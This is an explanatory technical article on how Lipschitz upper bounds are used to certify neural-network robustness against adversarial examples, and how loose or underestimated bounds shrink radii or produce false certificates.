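# Lipschitz upper bounds in neural network robustness certification, and how loose bounds shrink certified radii

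## Adversarial examples, robust radii and the Lipschitz condition

The Lipschitz constant of a function is a limit on how fast its output can change as its input changes. According to the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz first wrote down a version of the underlying inequality in 1864. The constant matters for neural networks because a change to the input too small for a person to notice can change a network's answer. Robustness certification is the attempt to prove, for a particular network and input, that no change below a stated size does this. Many certification methods start from a Lipschitz upper bound, a number that is provably no smaller than the network's Lipschitz constant. How much they can prove depends heavily on how close the bound is to the constant.

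### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For an image classifier, the input is a list of brightness values between 0 and 1, with one value per pixel for greyscale images and three for colour. An image from MNIST, a widely used benchmark of 28-by-28 greyscale handwritten digits, is a list of 784 numbers. The score function, F, maps an input to one score per class, so ten scores for ten digits. The predicted class is the one with the highest score, and the margin is the difference between the highest score and the second-highest. If the digit 7 scores 9.1 and the runner-up scores 6.4, the network predicts 7 with a margin of 2.7.

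A network's class scores change gradually as the pixels change, but its prediction switches abruptly when another class's score catches up with the highest one. An adversarial example is an input altered by a small, deliberately chosen change that switches the prediction. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) shows one for a traffic-sign classifier, where a slight alteration to the picture changes the prediction from "go right or straight" to "go left or straight".

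Two groups discovered the problem independently. Biggio, Corona and colleagues came from computer security, and in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, presented at a conference in 2013) they studied how an attacker could get a doctored sample past a deployed classifier. Szegedy and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example".

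Newer networks are also vulnerable to adversarial examples. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) attacked a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about pictures, with full access to its internals. They changed each pixel value by at most 4/255 of the brightness range, about 1.6%, and in one case the model described a cat where the photograph showed a dog. More than a third of the image pairs met their strict criterion, which required the model to name the substitute, confirm that it was present and deny the original. Such changes take little computation to find, but Brau and colleagues point out that they rarely occur by chance, so testing with ordinary noise reveals little about the worst case.

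### Measuring a change, and the true radius

To say that a change is small, one has to choose a way of measuring it. Suppose an image had only three pixels and someone altered them by (0.3, −0.4, 0). There are three common measures:

- The l1 norm adds up the absolute changes: 0.3 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.7.
- The l2 norm, or Euclidean length, is the square root of the summed squares: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- The l-infinity norm is the largest single change: 0.4.

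*SoK*, a survey of certified robustness by Li, Xie and Li (2020), describes the set of inputs within a fixed distance of a two-pixel image as a diamond under l1, a circle under l2 and a square under l-infinity. In many dimensions, the three sets differ greatly. A Euclidean budget of 0.3 on MNIST allows a change of 0.3 to one pixel, or of about 0.011 to all 784. An l-infinity budget of only 4/255 on the same images allows a change with a Euclidean length of 0.44 if every pixel changes by the full amount. A radius therefore means little without its norm. Much of the work on Lipschitz certification uses the Euclidean norm.

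For a fixed norm, the true radius of an input x is the distance from x to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. Wu and colleagues call it the maximum safe radius. It equals the distance from x to the decision boundary, the surface where two classes tie for the top score, and no correct certified radius can exceed it.

A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the true radius, and a failed attack gives no bound. The altered traffic sign lies at a Euclidean distance of 0.88 from the original, so the true radius at that image is at most 0.88. It is smaller if the search missed a closer adversarial example.

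### Why passing tests proves nothing by itself

One way to check robustness is to try many altered inputs and see whether the prediction changes. Let g(t) be the score of the original class minus the highest score among the other classes, at distance t from x along a straight line. The prediction stays the same as long as g(t) is positive. Suppose we test t = 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1 and find g(t) = 1 each time.

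The function g(t) = cos(20πt) passes all eleven tests, but it equals −1 midway between each pair of neighboring test points (t = 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95), so the prediction is different on ten stretches of the line. Testing ten times as finely does not help, because cos(200πt) passes those tests as well. Choosing the points more cleverly does not help either, because for any finite set of points, some function agrees with every measurement and gives a different prediction somewhere in between.

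A computer cannot feasibly check every altered version of an image, even though digital images take finitely many values. If each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image may stay the same or move up or down by one brightness level, there are up to 3^784 versions to check, roughly 10^374.

Brau and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which researchers show that a new defence withstands existing attacks, and stronger or merely better-tuned attacks later weaken it. They also plot the margin of ResNet-56, a standard image network, around one photograph from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour images. The margin is 10.2 at the photograph itself but falls to zero at a Euclidean distance of about 0.07. A large margin at one point is therefore reassuring only if there is a limit on how fast it can shrink as the input changes.

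### The Lipschitz condition

The Lipschitz condition is such a limit. For a function of one variable, it requires every straight line joining two points on the graph to have a slope between −L and L, for some fixed number L. Equivalently, if lines with slopes L and −L are drawn through any point on the graph, the rest of the graph stays in the wedges to the left and right.

Suppose that, in addition to the eleven test results, we have a proof that g is nowhere steeper than 10. Every t between 0 and 1 lies within 0.05 of a tested point, where g equals 1, so g cannot drop below 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 anywhere in that interval. The eleven measurements, which proved nothing about the untested points on their own, now give a lower bound on g at all of them. The slope bound also rules out cos(20πt), whose steepest slope is 20π, or about 63.

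For a network, with many inputs and several outputs, the condition reads

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′,

where the double bars stand for a norm. In words, the scores never differ by more than L times the distance between the inputs. The condition applies to the score function. The predicted class jumps at the decision boundary, and no function that jumps can satisfy it, so a "Lipschitz classifier" is shorthand for a classifier whose scores are Lipschitz.

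If L is a valid Lipschitz constant, so is every larger number. The smallest valid one is the best Lipschitz constant, L*. For the sine function, L* is 1, and 5 is a valid but loose bound. For a differentiable function with a single output, on a region without holes or dents, L* equals the gradient's greatest length, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) set out in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*.

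A Lipschitz upper bound, written L̂, is a computed number that has been proved to be at least L*. The proof is essential because the natural way to estimate L*, which is to sample pairs of inputs and keep the steepest slope between them, gives a number that never exceeds L* and can fall below it. On the eleven tests of cos(20πt), this estimate is zero. A certifier that relied on a number below L* could declare unsafe inputs safe. Using a number above L* avoids this error but makes the certified radii smaller.

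A Lipschitz constant also depends on the region it covers. The function x² has no Lipschitz constant on the whole real line because its slope grows without limit, but its slope never exceeds 2 between 0 and 1, or 20 between 0 and 10. For networks, a global constant is valid over the entire input space, while a local constant is valid only within a stated region around one input. The best local constant is never larger than the best global one and can be far smaller, but it must be computed separately for each input and does not apply outside its region.

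The link between these bounds and adversarial examples goes back to Szegedy and colleagues, who bounded how much each layer of a network could magnify a perturbation and multiplied the bounds together. The products were large, and they offered this as a preliminary explanation of the instability they had found. But a large upper bound does not show that a network is fragile, because the network may be stable and the bound loose. Products of this kind can be very loose, as Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) note in *LipNeXt*. It is much safer to infer robustness from a small bound, because if the margin is also large, no adversarial example can exist nearby.

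### What a certifier proves

A certifier is a program that takes a network and an input and tries to prove that the prediction cannot change within some distance of that input. The distance it proves is the certified radius. A Lipschitz certifier computes this radius by dividing the margin by L̂, up to a constant factor that depends on the norm.

A certifier is sound if it never certifies an input whose prediction can change within the stated radius. A program that certifies nothing is therefore sound, but Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, calls such a certifier vacuous. A certifier is complete if it certifies every input that is robust. Both terms come from logic, where a proof method is sound if everything it proves is true and complete if it can prove everything that is true (*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, 2022).

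A sound certifier never certifies a radius larger than the true radius. If it certifies the traffic-sign image at a radius of 0.30, then given the attack at 0.88, the true radius lies between 0.30 and 0.88. A better attack or a better certifier could narrow this gap.

Lipschitz certifiers are generally sound but incomplete. They overestimate the network's sensitivity, so they underestimate its robustness. When a certifier fails to certify an input, the input may have an adversarial example nearby, or the bound may be too loose to rule one out, and the result does not show which.

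Incompleteness is hard to avoid at scale. For networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, complete verification is NP-complete, so no known algorithm for it stays fast as the network grows. Li and colleagues also report that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a certified radius that is even a fixed fraction of the radius a complete method would certify.

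Researchers compare whole networks by their certified accuracy at radius ε, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the certifier certifies at ε. Some papers call it certified robust accuracy or verified robust accuracy. If the certifier certifies 80 of 100 test images at radius 0.3, and the network misclassifies two of those 80, certified accuracy at 0.3 is 78%. With a sound certifier, this figure is a lower bound on the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and is robust on at that radius. Accuracy under the best available attack is an upper bound on the same share.

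The two misclassified images in that example hold valid certificates, because a certificate guarantees that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues observe that if a model is confidently wrong at an input, the certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Certifying correctness would require the right answer in advance. In the extreme case, a network whose scores never change and are highest for the digit 7 has a best Lipschitz constant of zero and an unlimited true radius at every input. Its certified accuracy at any radius is the share of sevens in the test set.

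## From a Lipschitz upper bound to a certified radius

To certify a radius, it is enough to bound how fast the gap between the top score and any other score can shrink as the input moves. A Lipschitz constant for the score function gives this bound after a few lines of algebra.

### The margin certificate

Let y be the predicted class at x, j any other class, and δ a change to the input. Let Δ = F(x + δ) − F(x) be the resulting change in the scores, so that Δ_y is the change in the score of class y. All lengths in this derivation are Euclidean.

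1. ‖Δ‖ ≤ L‖δ‖. This is the Lipschitz condition, applied to the two inputs x and x + δ.
2. |Δ_y − Δ_j| ≤ √2 · √(Δ_y² + Δ_j²) ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖. The first inequality holds for any two numbers, because (a − b)² = 2(a² + b²) − (a + b)². The second holds because two entries of a list cannot be longer than the whole list. Together with step 1, this makes every score difference (√2)L-Lipschitz.
3. F_y(x + δ) − F_j(x + δ) ≥ m(x) − √2 · L‖δ‖. The gap between y and j starts at m(x) or more, since the margin is the gap to the closest rival, and step 2 limits how much of it can disappear.
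4. The right-hand side is positive whenever ‖δ‖ < m(x)/(√2 · L). This holds for every rival j at once, so y keeps the highest score.

Step 1 also holds with any upper bound L̂ in place of L, so a certifier can report m(x)/(√2 · L̂) as its certified radius.

The √2 comes from the worst case, in which the top score falls and the runner-up rises by the same amount. Suppose the score vector can move a Euclidean distance of 1. If only the top score falls, it falls by 1 and the gap narrows by 1. If the top score falls by about 0.71 and the runner-up rises by about 0.71, the vector moves the same distance, but the gap narrows by about 1.41, or √2.

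Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved this margin form of the certificate in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. Szegedy and colleagues had already bounded the Lipschitz constants of layers, and the new proposition turned such a bound into a radius within which there are no adversarial examples. Tsuzuku and colleagues measure the margin from the score of the true class, so a positive radius also implies a correct prediction, but the algebra is the same with the predicted class. They also note that if a network ends in a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, the certifier can use the scores from before the softmax.

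Suppose a network gives an input the scores (5, 3, 1), so the margin is 2. With L = 1, the certified radius is 2/1.414, or about 1.41. With L̂ = 50, it is 2/70.7, or about 0.028.

A network that outputs its three inputs unchanged has L* = 1. At the input (5, 3, 1), the nearest tie is at (4, 4, 1), a distance of √2 away, so the true radius is 1.41 and the certificate with L = 1 is exact. With L̂ = 50, the certified radius would be 0.028.

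### Other norms

The lp norm of a list raises the absolute values of its entries to the power p, adds them up and takes the p-th root. Brau and colleagues give the certificate for any such norm, provided that L is the Lipschitz constant with that norm on both the inputs and the scores:

certified radius = m(x) / (2^(1/q) · L̂), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The number q is called the conjugate of p. Only step 2 of the derivation changes. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on a sum of products, now gives |Δ_y − Δ_j| ≤ 2^(1/q) · ‖Δ‖_p.

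| Norm | q | Factor | Certified radius for scores (5, 3, 1), L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | ∞ | 1 | 2 |
| l2 | 2 | √2 | 1.41 |
| l-infinity | 1 | 2 | 1 |

If the output change is measured in l-infinity, each score can change by the full bound, so the gap between two scores can shrink by up to twice the bound. In l1, the bound limits the sum of the absolute changes across all scores, so the gap can shrink by at most the bound. L also depends on the norm, so a network with L = 1 in one norm will usually have a different constant in another.

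Step 2 concerns only the scores, so the factor depends on the norm chosen for them. Luo and colleagues define Lipschitz constants with one norm on the inputs and another on the outputs. For example, if we use the l-infinity norm for the pixels and the l2 norm for the scores, the certificate gives an l-infinity radius and the factor is √2.

### A separate constant for each pair of classes

A single Lipschitz constant for the whole list of scores often overstates how fast the gap between two classes can close, because it applies the fastest possible rate to every pair. The scores for two similar classes, for example, may rise and fall together, so their difference hardly changes even when each score changes quickly.

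Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, first give each class i its own constant K_i and let the gap between classes y and j close at the rate K_y + K_j. This assumes that the top score falls as fast as it can while the rival rises as fast as it can. Their tighter version bounds the difference directly. If L_yj is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of F_y − F_j, step 2 becomes unnecessary, the √2 disappears, and the certified radius is the smallest value of

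(F_y(x) − F_j(x)) / L_yj over all rivals j.

Such constants are easy to obtain when the last layer is an ordinary weighted sum. The difference between the two scores is then a weighted sum of the last layer's inputs, with weights w_y − w_j, where w_y and w_j are the lists of weights that produce each score. Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore use L_yj = L_sub · ‖w_y − w_j‖, where L_sub is a Lipschitz bound for everything before the last layer. If w_y = (3, 4), w_j = (3, 3) and L_sub = 1, the separate class constants are 5 and 4.24, which add up to 9.24, but the constant for the pair is 1. Using the pair constant instead of the sum makes the certified radius against that rival more than nine times as large.

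With pairwise constants, the runner-up may no longer be the class that limits the radius. For the earlier scores (5, 3, 1), if the constant is 0.6 for the first and second classes and 1.4 for the first and third, the second class allows a radius of 2/0.6 = 3.33, but the third allows only 4/1.4 = 2.86. The certifier therefore has to check every rival class. The certified radius of 2.86 is still twice the radius given by the single constant L = 1.

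These constants do not depend on the input, so a certifier computes them once and reuses them. Leino and colleagues certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds this way, compared with 5.8 seconds for a method that computes local bounds. They also build the check into the network as an additional output, equal to the highest score that any class other than the predicted one could reach within distance ε of the input. If this output is the largest, the network abstains. If the check uses ε/2 instead, any two inputs within ε of each other get the same prediction unless the network abstains on either one, because their midpoint lies within ε/2 of each input and must share both predictions.

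### A bound on the gradient near one input

A certificate at x needs only a local constant, valid for the inputs that the change could reach. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, used this a year before the margin form appeared. Choose a distance R, and let G_j(R) be the greatest length of the gradient of F_y − F_j anywhere within R of x. Their theorem certifies the radius

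min { (F_y(x) − F_j(x)) / G_j(R) over all j, R }.

In the proof, the change in the score gap from x to x + δ is written as the integral of the gap's slope along the straight line between them. For an lp radius, Hölder's inequality bounds the slope by the gradient's lq norm times ‖δ‖. G_j(R) bounds that norm at every point on the line as long as the line stays within R of x. The proof has no bound on the gradient beyond R, so the certified radius cannot exceed R.

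The certified radius depends on the choice of R. Suppose the gap to the only rival class is 2 and the gradient bound is 1 + R. Then R = 0.5 certifies only 0.5, because the certified radius cannot exceed R. R = 3 also certifies only 0.5, because the gradient bound rises to 4. The best choice is R = 1, where the gradient bound is 2 and both limits equal 1. Hein and Andriushchenko search for the best R separately for each input.

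They argue that a good classifier should be nearly flat over large regions and change steeply only between classes. A global constant has to cover the steep regions, even when the input is far from them. In their experiments on networks with one hidden layer, the radius from the global constant was on average 69% of the radius from a local constant for a plainly trained MNIST network. It was only 13% for a CIFAR-10 network trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

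Hein and Andriushchenko concluded that global constants would be too coarse for deep networks, though later work on training has weakened that conclusion. Their local bound was hard to extend because the computation it requires grows rapidly with the number of layers. Their theorem also requires a differentiable network, which excludes ReLU units. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, removed this restriction by replacing the gradient with directional derivatives, which exist even at the kink of a ReLU.

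### Overestimates cost radius, underestimates make certificates false

Overestimating the Lipschitz constant only shrinks the certified radius, but underestimating it invalidates step 1 of the derivation, so the certificate can be false. For example, if a certifier uses L = 0.5 instead of 1 for the earlier network that outputs its inputs unchanged, it reports a radius of 2.83 at (5, 3, 1). But the input (3.9, 4.1, 1) is only 1.56 away, and the network assigns it to the second class.

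Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found a bug in Leino and colleagues' software that made it compute Lipschitz constants far too small for networks with small weights. To exploit it, they trained an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. The two changes cancel, so the network's scores and real sensitivity stayed essentially the same.

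The certifier reported that 98.42% of test images were correctly classified and robust at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues then found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, even though the software had certified all 8,682. The 98.42% figure should have looked suspicious, because in the experiments of Leino and colleagues, a network trained specially for certification reached 62.8% at the same radius and an ordinarily trained one reached 0%. But a user who didn't have those results for comparison would have thought the figure was excellent.

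The same software also certified inputs at any radius when all their scores were equal. The margin of such an input is zero, so its correct certified radius is zero too. Tobler and colleagues could find these inputs by searching for ones that drove every score to zero. They reported both bugs to the developers.

### CLEVER and gradient masking

Underestimates can come from bugs or from estimating the constant from samples. Sampling is tempting because a good upper bound is hard to compute for a large network. The best-known sampling method is CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues introduced as an attack-independent robustness score that works on large image networks.

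CLEVER starts from the local gradient bound above, but it estimates the greatest gradient length instead of bounding it. It samples random inputs around x in batches, computes the gradient of the score difference at each input, and keeps the greatest length from each batch. It then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to fit a distribution with a finite upper end to these batch maxima. That upper end is the estimate of the local Lipschitz constant, and the CLEVER score is the score gap divided by this estimate. The fit can correct for some of what the samples missed, so the method is better than taking the greatest sampled length. But the estimate is not guaranteed to be at least as large as the true constant.

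In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." Gradient masking is anything that makes a network's gradients uninformative without making the network robust. Goodfellow's example puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary, fragile network, rounding each pixel to one of 255 levels. The network works almost as before and is still fragile. But the staircase is flat everywhere except at its jumps, so the gradient at a random sample is almost surely zero, and CLEVER treats the network as constant.

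A staircase with jumps has no Lipschitz constant, so CLEVER was arguably never meant for it. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep, narrow ramp, which makes the function Lipschitz with a very large constant. The samples still miss the ramps if these are narrow enough. If the ramps take up a billionth of each step, their slope is about a billion. For a 784-pixel image, there is still about a 98% chance that every pixel of 20,000 random samples lands on a flat part. Goodfellow adds that computer rounding can flatten gradients in a similar way, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

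Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied six months later in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) with three points. First, CLEVER uses the scores before the final softmax, which avoids one common cause of vanishing gradients. Second, it is meant for designers who can see inside the network, not for outsiders who can only query it. Third, when a designer knows that a layer such as a staircase function masks the gradient, CLEVER can compute gradients as if that layer passed its input through unchanged, because the layer's output is close to its input.

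They tested this last remedy on a 121-layer network for classifying ImageNet photographs, using two masking layers. One cut each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and the other applied JPEG compression. Neither layer inflated the CLEVER score. With the runner-up as the rival class, it was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 with the bit reduction and 0.115 with the compression. An attack on the same images needed an average change of 0.206, which is consistent with the scores being lower bounds on average, though some individual scores could still be too high.

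The reply addresses masking that the user knows about. Goodfellow had already granted that such a user might get reasonable estimates, for instance by removing the staircase, and was more worried about failures that nobody notices. The reply also doesn't fix the basic weakness of finite sampling, which remains even when the gradients are perfectly informative. CLEVER can be useful for comparing networks, but it does not certify their robustness. Tsuzuku and colleagues likewise say that approximations of the local Lipschitz constant "cannot provide certification".

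### Approaching a spectral norm from below or from above

Underestimates can also come from a calculation that looks exact. Most Lipschitz upper bounds for networks start from the spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Computers find this norm by successive approximation, and if the approximations approach it from below, the computed value can be too small.

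Power iteration, the classical method for estimating a matrix's spectral norm, starts with a random vector of length 1. It multiplies the vector by the matrix and then by the matrix's transpose, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round turns the vector towards the direction that the matrix stretches most. The estimate is the factor by which the matrix stretches the current vector. The matrix can't stretch any vector by more than its spectral norm, so the estimate is never too high, and it is generally too low until the process has fully converged.

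Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, proposed an alternative that approaches the spectral norm from above. The spectral norm is the largest of a matrix's singular values, which are the factors by which it stretches vectors along its main directions. Gram iteration repeatedly multiplies the matrix by its own transpose, which squares all the singular values each time. It then takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, and takes further roots to undo the earlier squarings. The estimate is never too low because the sum includes the term for the largest singular value and the other terms are never negative. Each squaring increases the largest value's share of the sum, so the excess shrinks.

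Take a matrix that stretches one coordinate by 3 and the other by 2, so that its spectral norm is 3. If power iteration starts from a vector with equal coordinates, the two methods give:

| Estimate | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.550 | √(3² + 2²) = 3.606 |
| Second | 2.859 | (3⁴ + 2⁴)^(1/4) = 3.138 |
| Third | 2.969 | (3⁸ + 2⁸)^(1/8) = 3.014 |

A certifier can stop Gram iteration at any step and still have a valid upper bound, but stopping power iteration early makes the certified radius too large. Power iteration is also slow when the two largest singular values are close together. In a comparison by Delattre and colleagues, Gram iteration reached the limit of numerical precision in fewer than 12 steps, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000. However, each Gram step takes more computation because it multiplies matrices together, whereas power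 iteration multiplies a matrix by a vector.

Small errors compound over many layers. If a certifier multiplies ten spectral norms and each is 1% too low, the product is almost 10% too low and the radius about 11% too large. The certificate may still be correct, since the product of the layer norms usually exceeds L* by much more than that. But the proof no longer holds, because the certificate's correctness now depends on the size of that gap, which the certifier has not measured.

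Leino and colleagues use power iteration and accept rough estimates during training, provided a true upper bound replaces them afterwards. For certification, they run power iteration to convergence, which makes the error small but does not prove that it is zero. Tsuzuku and colleagues add a correction that turns the estimate into an upper bound with known probability. With one random start, they can guarantee only about a 20% chance that the corrected value is an upper bound. Taking the largest corrected value from 128 random starts reduces the chance of failure to below one in a trillion.

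Tobler and colleagues wanted a proof without any such chance, so they chose Gram iteration. They wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that the code certifies only robust predictions, provided the network itself runs without rounding errors.

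## Which networks satisfy the Lipschitz condition

A Lipschitz certificate requires a finite Lipschitz constant, a known upper bound on it, and a guarantee that the bound holds for the program that runs. Brau and colleagues point out that almost any network built from standard layers has a finite constant, but its value is unknown after ordinary training. A bound derived for exact arithmetic can also fail on a computer, because the computer rounds nearly every result.

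### Constants of the standard layers

A network applies its layers one after another, so the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on the network's constant. If one layer stretches distances by at most a factor of 3 and the next by at most a factor of 2, together they stretch distances by at most a factor of 6. A network therefore has a finite constant whenever all its layers do. Some networks also add a layer's input back to its output, which gives a combined constant of at most 1 plus the layer's own.

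A linear layer computes Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of biases. The biases cancel when we subtract one output from another, so the layer's Lipschitz constant depends only on W. The constant is the spectral norm of W for Euclidean distances and the largest row sum of absolute weights for l-infinity distances. If W is the single row (3, 4), the constant is 5 for Euclidean distances and 7 for l-infinity distances.

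A convolutional layer, which slides a small set of weights across the image, is also linear. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) gives its Lipschitz constant as the spectral norm of the whole operation, which can exceed the norm of the weights. For example, sliding the weights (1, 1) along a row of equal pixels that wraps around at the end doubles every value. The constant is 2, although the Euclidean norm of (1, 1) is only 1.41.

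ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each window of the image, and that value cannot change by more than the largest change inside the window. Its Euclidean constant is also 1 if the windows do not overlap. If they do, one pixel can be the largest in several windows, and the constant can reach the square root of the number of windows that share a pixel.

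For smooth activation functions, the constant is the steepest slope. Luo recomputed these constants and checked them numerically, because some published values were wrong:

| Function | Best constant | Where it is steepest |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | any positive input |
| Tanh | 1 | 0 |
| Sigmoid | 1/4 | 0 |
| Softmax | 1/2 | two classes tied at 50% each |
| Swish | about 1.1 | about 2.4 |
| GELU | about 1.13 | about 1.41 |

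The sigmoid maps any number to an output s between 0 and 1. Its slope is s(1 − s), which peaks at 1/4 when s = 1/2. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) uses 1/2 instead, which is valid but doubles the Lipschitz bound at every sigmoid layer. In a network with five such layers, each with a weight matrix of spectral norm 4, the bound is 32 instead of 1, so the certified radius is 32 times smaller than it needs to be. According to Luo, an earlier paper by Virmaux and Scaman used 1 for the sigmoid, which would give a bound of 1,024.

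More seriously, the softmax formula that Ruan and colleagues print can underestimate the Lipschitz constant if taken literally. The slope of softmax depends on the output probabilities, but their formula uses the input scores. If all scores lie between 0 and 0.1, the formula gives at most 0.11, while the probabilities of two tied classes change at a rate of 0.25.

GELU and Swish, which are common in newer networks, have Lipschitz constants slightly above 1. If a certifier used a constant of 1 for GELU, as is correct for ReLU, its certificates would no longer be valid. Over twelve layers, the product of the layer constants would be too small by a factor of more than four.

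### Bounded inputs are not enough

Networks with bounded inputs are not always Lipschitz, although Wu and colleagues state that they are. The square root of x is a counterexample on the interval from 0 to 1, the range of pixel values in images. Between 0 and 0.0001 it rises by 0.01, an average slope of 100, and between 0 and 0.000001 its average slope is 1,000. No finite number limits the slope near zero. A network that began by taking the square root of each pixel's brightness would therefore have bounded inputs but, in general, no Lipschitz constant.

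Ruan and colleagues state in a lemma that if the norm of a network's Jacobian, its matrix of partial derivatives, never exceeds K on a box of inputs, then K is a valid Lipschitz constant on that box. Such a K exists if the Jacobian is continuous and the box is closed and bounded, because a continuous function has a maximum on such a region. The square root has no such K on an interval that includes zero, because its slope is infinite there.

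The mistake does not affect the networks that Wu and colleagues studied, because the layers they list, such as convolutions, ReLU, max-pooling, sigmoid and softmax, have finite Lipschitz constants even on unbounded inputs.

### Why dot-product attention has no global constant

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, contain attention layers, for which the bound on the inputs does matter. A transformer represents each token in its input sequence, such as a piece of a word or a patch of an image, as a list of numbers. An attention layer applies a linear transformation to all the tokens and replaces each token with a weighted average of the results. It computes the weights by taking dot products between tokens and passing them through softmax, so the input determines both the weights and the values being averaged.

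Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this layer has no finite global constant in any lp norm. The reason is already visible when each token is a single number. Token i then becomes the average of all tokens x_j, with weights proportional to exp(a · x_i · x_j) for some fixed number a. If x_i = 0, every dot product is zero and all N tokens get equal weight. The slope of the output with respect to x_i at that point is

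a · (variance of the tokens) + 1/N.

A small change to x_i shifts weight towards tokens on one side of zero. When the tokens are farther apart, the weights shift faster and each shift moves the average further. The tokens can be any distance apart, so the average's slope with respect to x_i has no upper limit. With a = 1 and the three tokens 0, s and −s, for example, the slope is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100.

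Restricting the size of the tokens restores a finite constant. Luo gives a bound by Castin and colleagues for n tokens within distance r of zero:

√3 · ‖W_V‖ · √(‖A‖² · r⁴ · (4n + 1) + n),

where W_V is the matrix that transforms the tokens before averaging and A is the matrix that determines the dot products. With 100 tokens and both norms equal to 1, the bound is about 39 for r = 1 and about 3,470 for r = 10. A newer bound that Luo attributes to Yudin and colleagues (2025) also uses the attention weights at a particular input. It can be much smaller when each token puts nearly all its weight on one other token, because softmax is then almost flat.

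*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that the restriction matters little in practice, because real inputs form a finite set. Every function on a finite set of points has a Lipschitz constant, so the argument shows that a constant exists, but it doesn't show how large it is. Kim and colleagues warn that the constant can be too large to help. They add that each attention layer receives the previous layer's output, so the permitted range differs from layer to layer and depends on the trained weights.

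Layer normalisation, another standard part of transformers, can have a finite but large Lipschitz constant. It subtracts the mean of a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Brau and colleagues note that its slope grows without limit as the standard deviation approaches zero, yet Kim and colleagues derive a finite bound. Both can be right because software normally adds a small number, often 0.00001, to the variance before dividing. This limits the slope, but with 0.00001 it can still reach about 316 in a single layer.

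### Transformers with a Lipschitz bound

Another option is to change the attention layer. Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with the negative squared distance between tokens and used the same weight matrix for both tokens in each comparison. This "L2 attention" has a finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Their upper bound in the Euclidean norm still grows with the sequence length N, roughly as √N · log N.

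In language-modelling tests with a fixed learning rate, the standard transformer reached its best test loss, 1.017, with 8 layers and failed to train with more than 10. The L2 version reached 1.008 with 12 layers. Dividing its attention by the l-infinity upper bound, so that the attention could no longer increase l-infinity distances, raised the best loss modestly, to 1.029, but required 16 layers to reach it. The experiments did not measure certified robustness.

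In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and Cesista (2025) kept a Lipschitz bound on the entire transformer throughout training. A small model trained on Shakespeare's text reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2. A model with 145 million parameters, trained on internet text, reached 21% accuracy with a bound below 10. For the larger model to match the 39.4% accuracy of an ordinary transformer, they had to let the bound rise to 10^264.

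That last model has a finite Lipschitz constant, but its known upper bound is too large to be useful for certification. With a margin of 10, the certified radius would be about 7 × 10^−264. The true constant may be far smaller, but nobody has proved that it is.

In 2026, Hu and colleagues avoided the problem by building LipNeXt, a certified image classifier with up to billions of parameters and no attention layers. Brau and colleagues wrote the same year that they knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They saw Lipschitz transformers as more useful for stabilising training.

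### Rounding breaks the condition

Even a network with a small, proven Lipschitz constant can violate its bound when it runs, because the computer rounds after nearly every operation. Most networks store their numbers in float32, which has about seven significant decimal digits.

The function 1 + x has Lipschitz constant 1, but computing it in float32 can violate that bound. The input x = 2^−24 gives exactly 1, because the sum lies halfway between two adjacent float32 numbers and the tie rounds to 1. The next larger input gives about 1.00000012. The inputs differ by about 7 × 10^−15 and the outputs by about 1.2 × 10^−7, which is about 17 million times as much.

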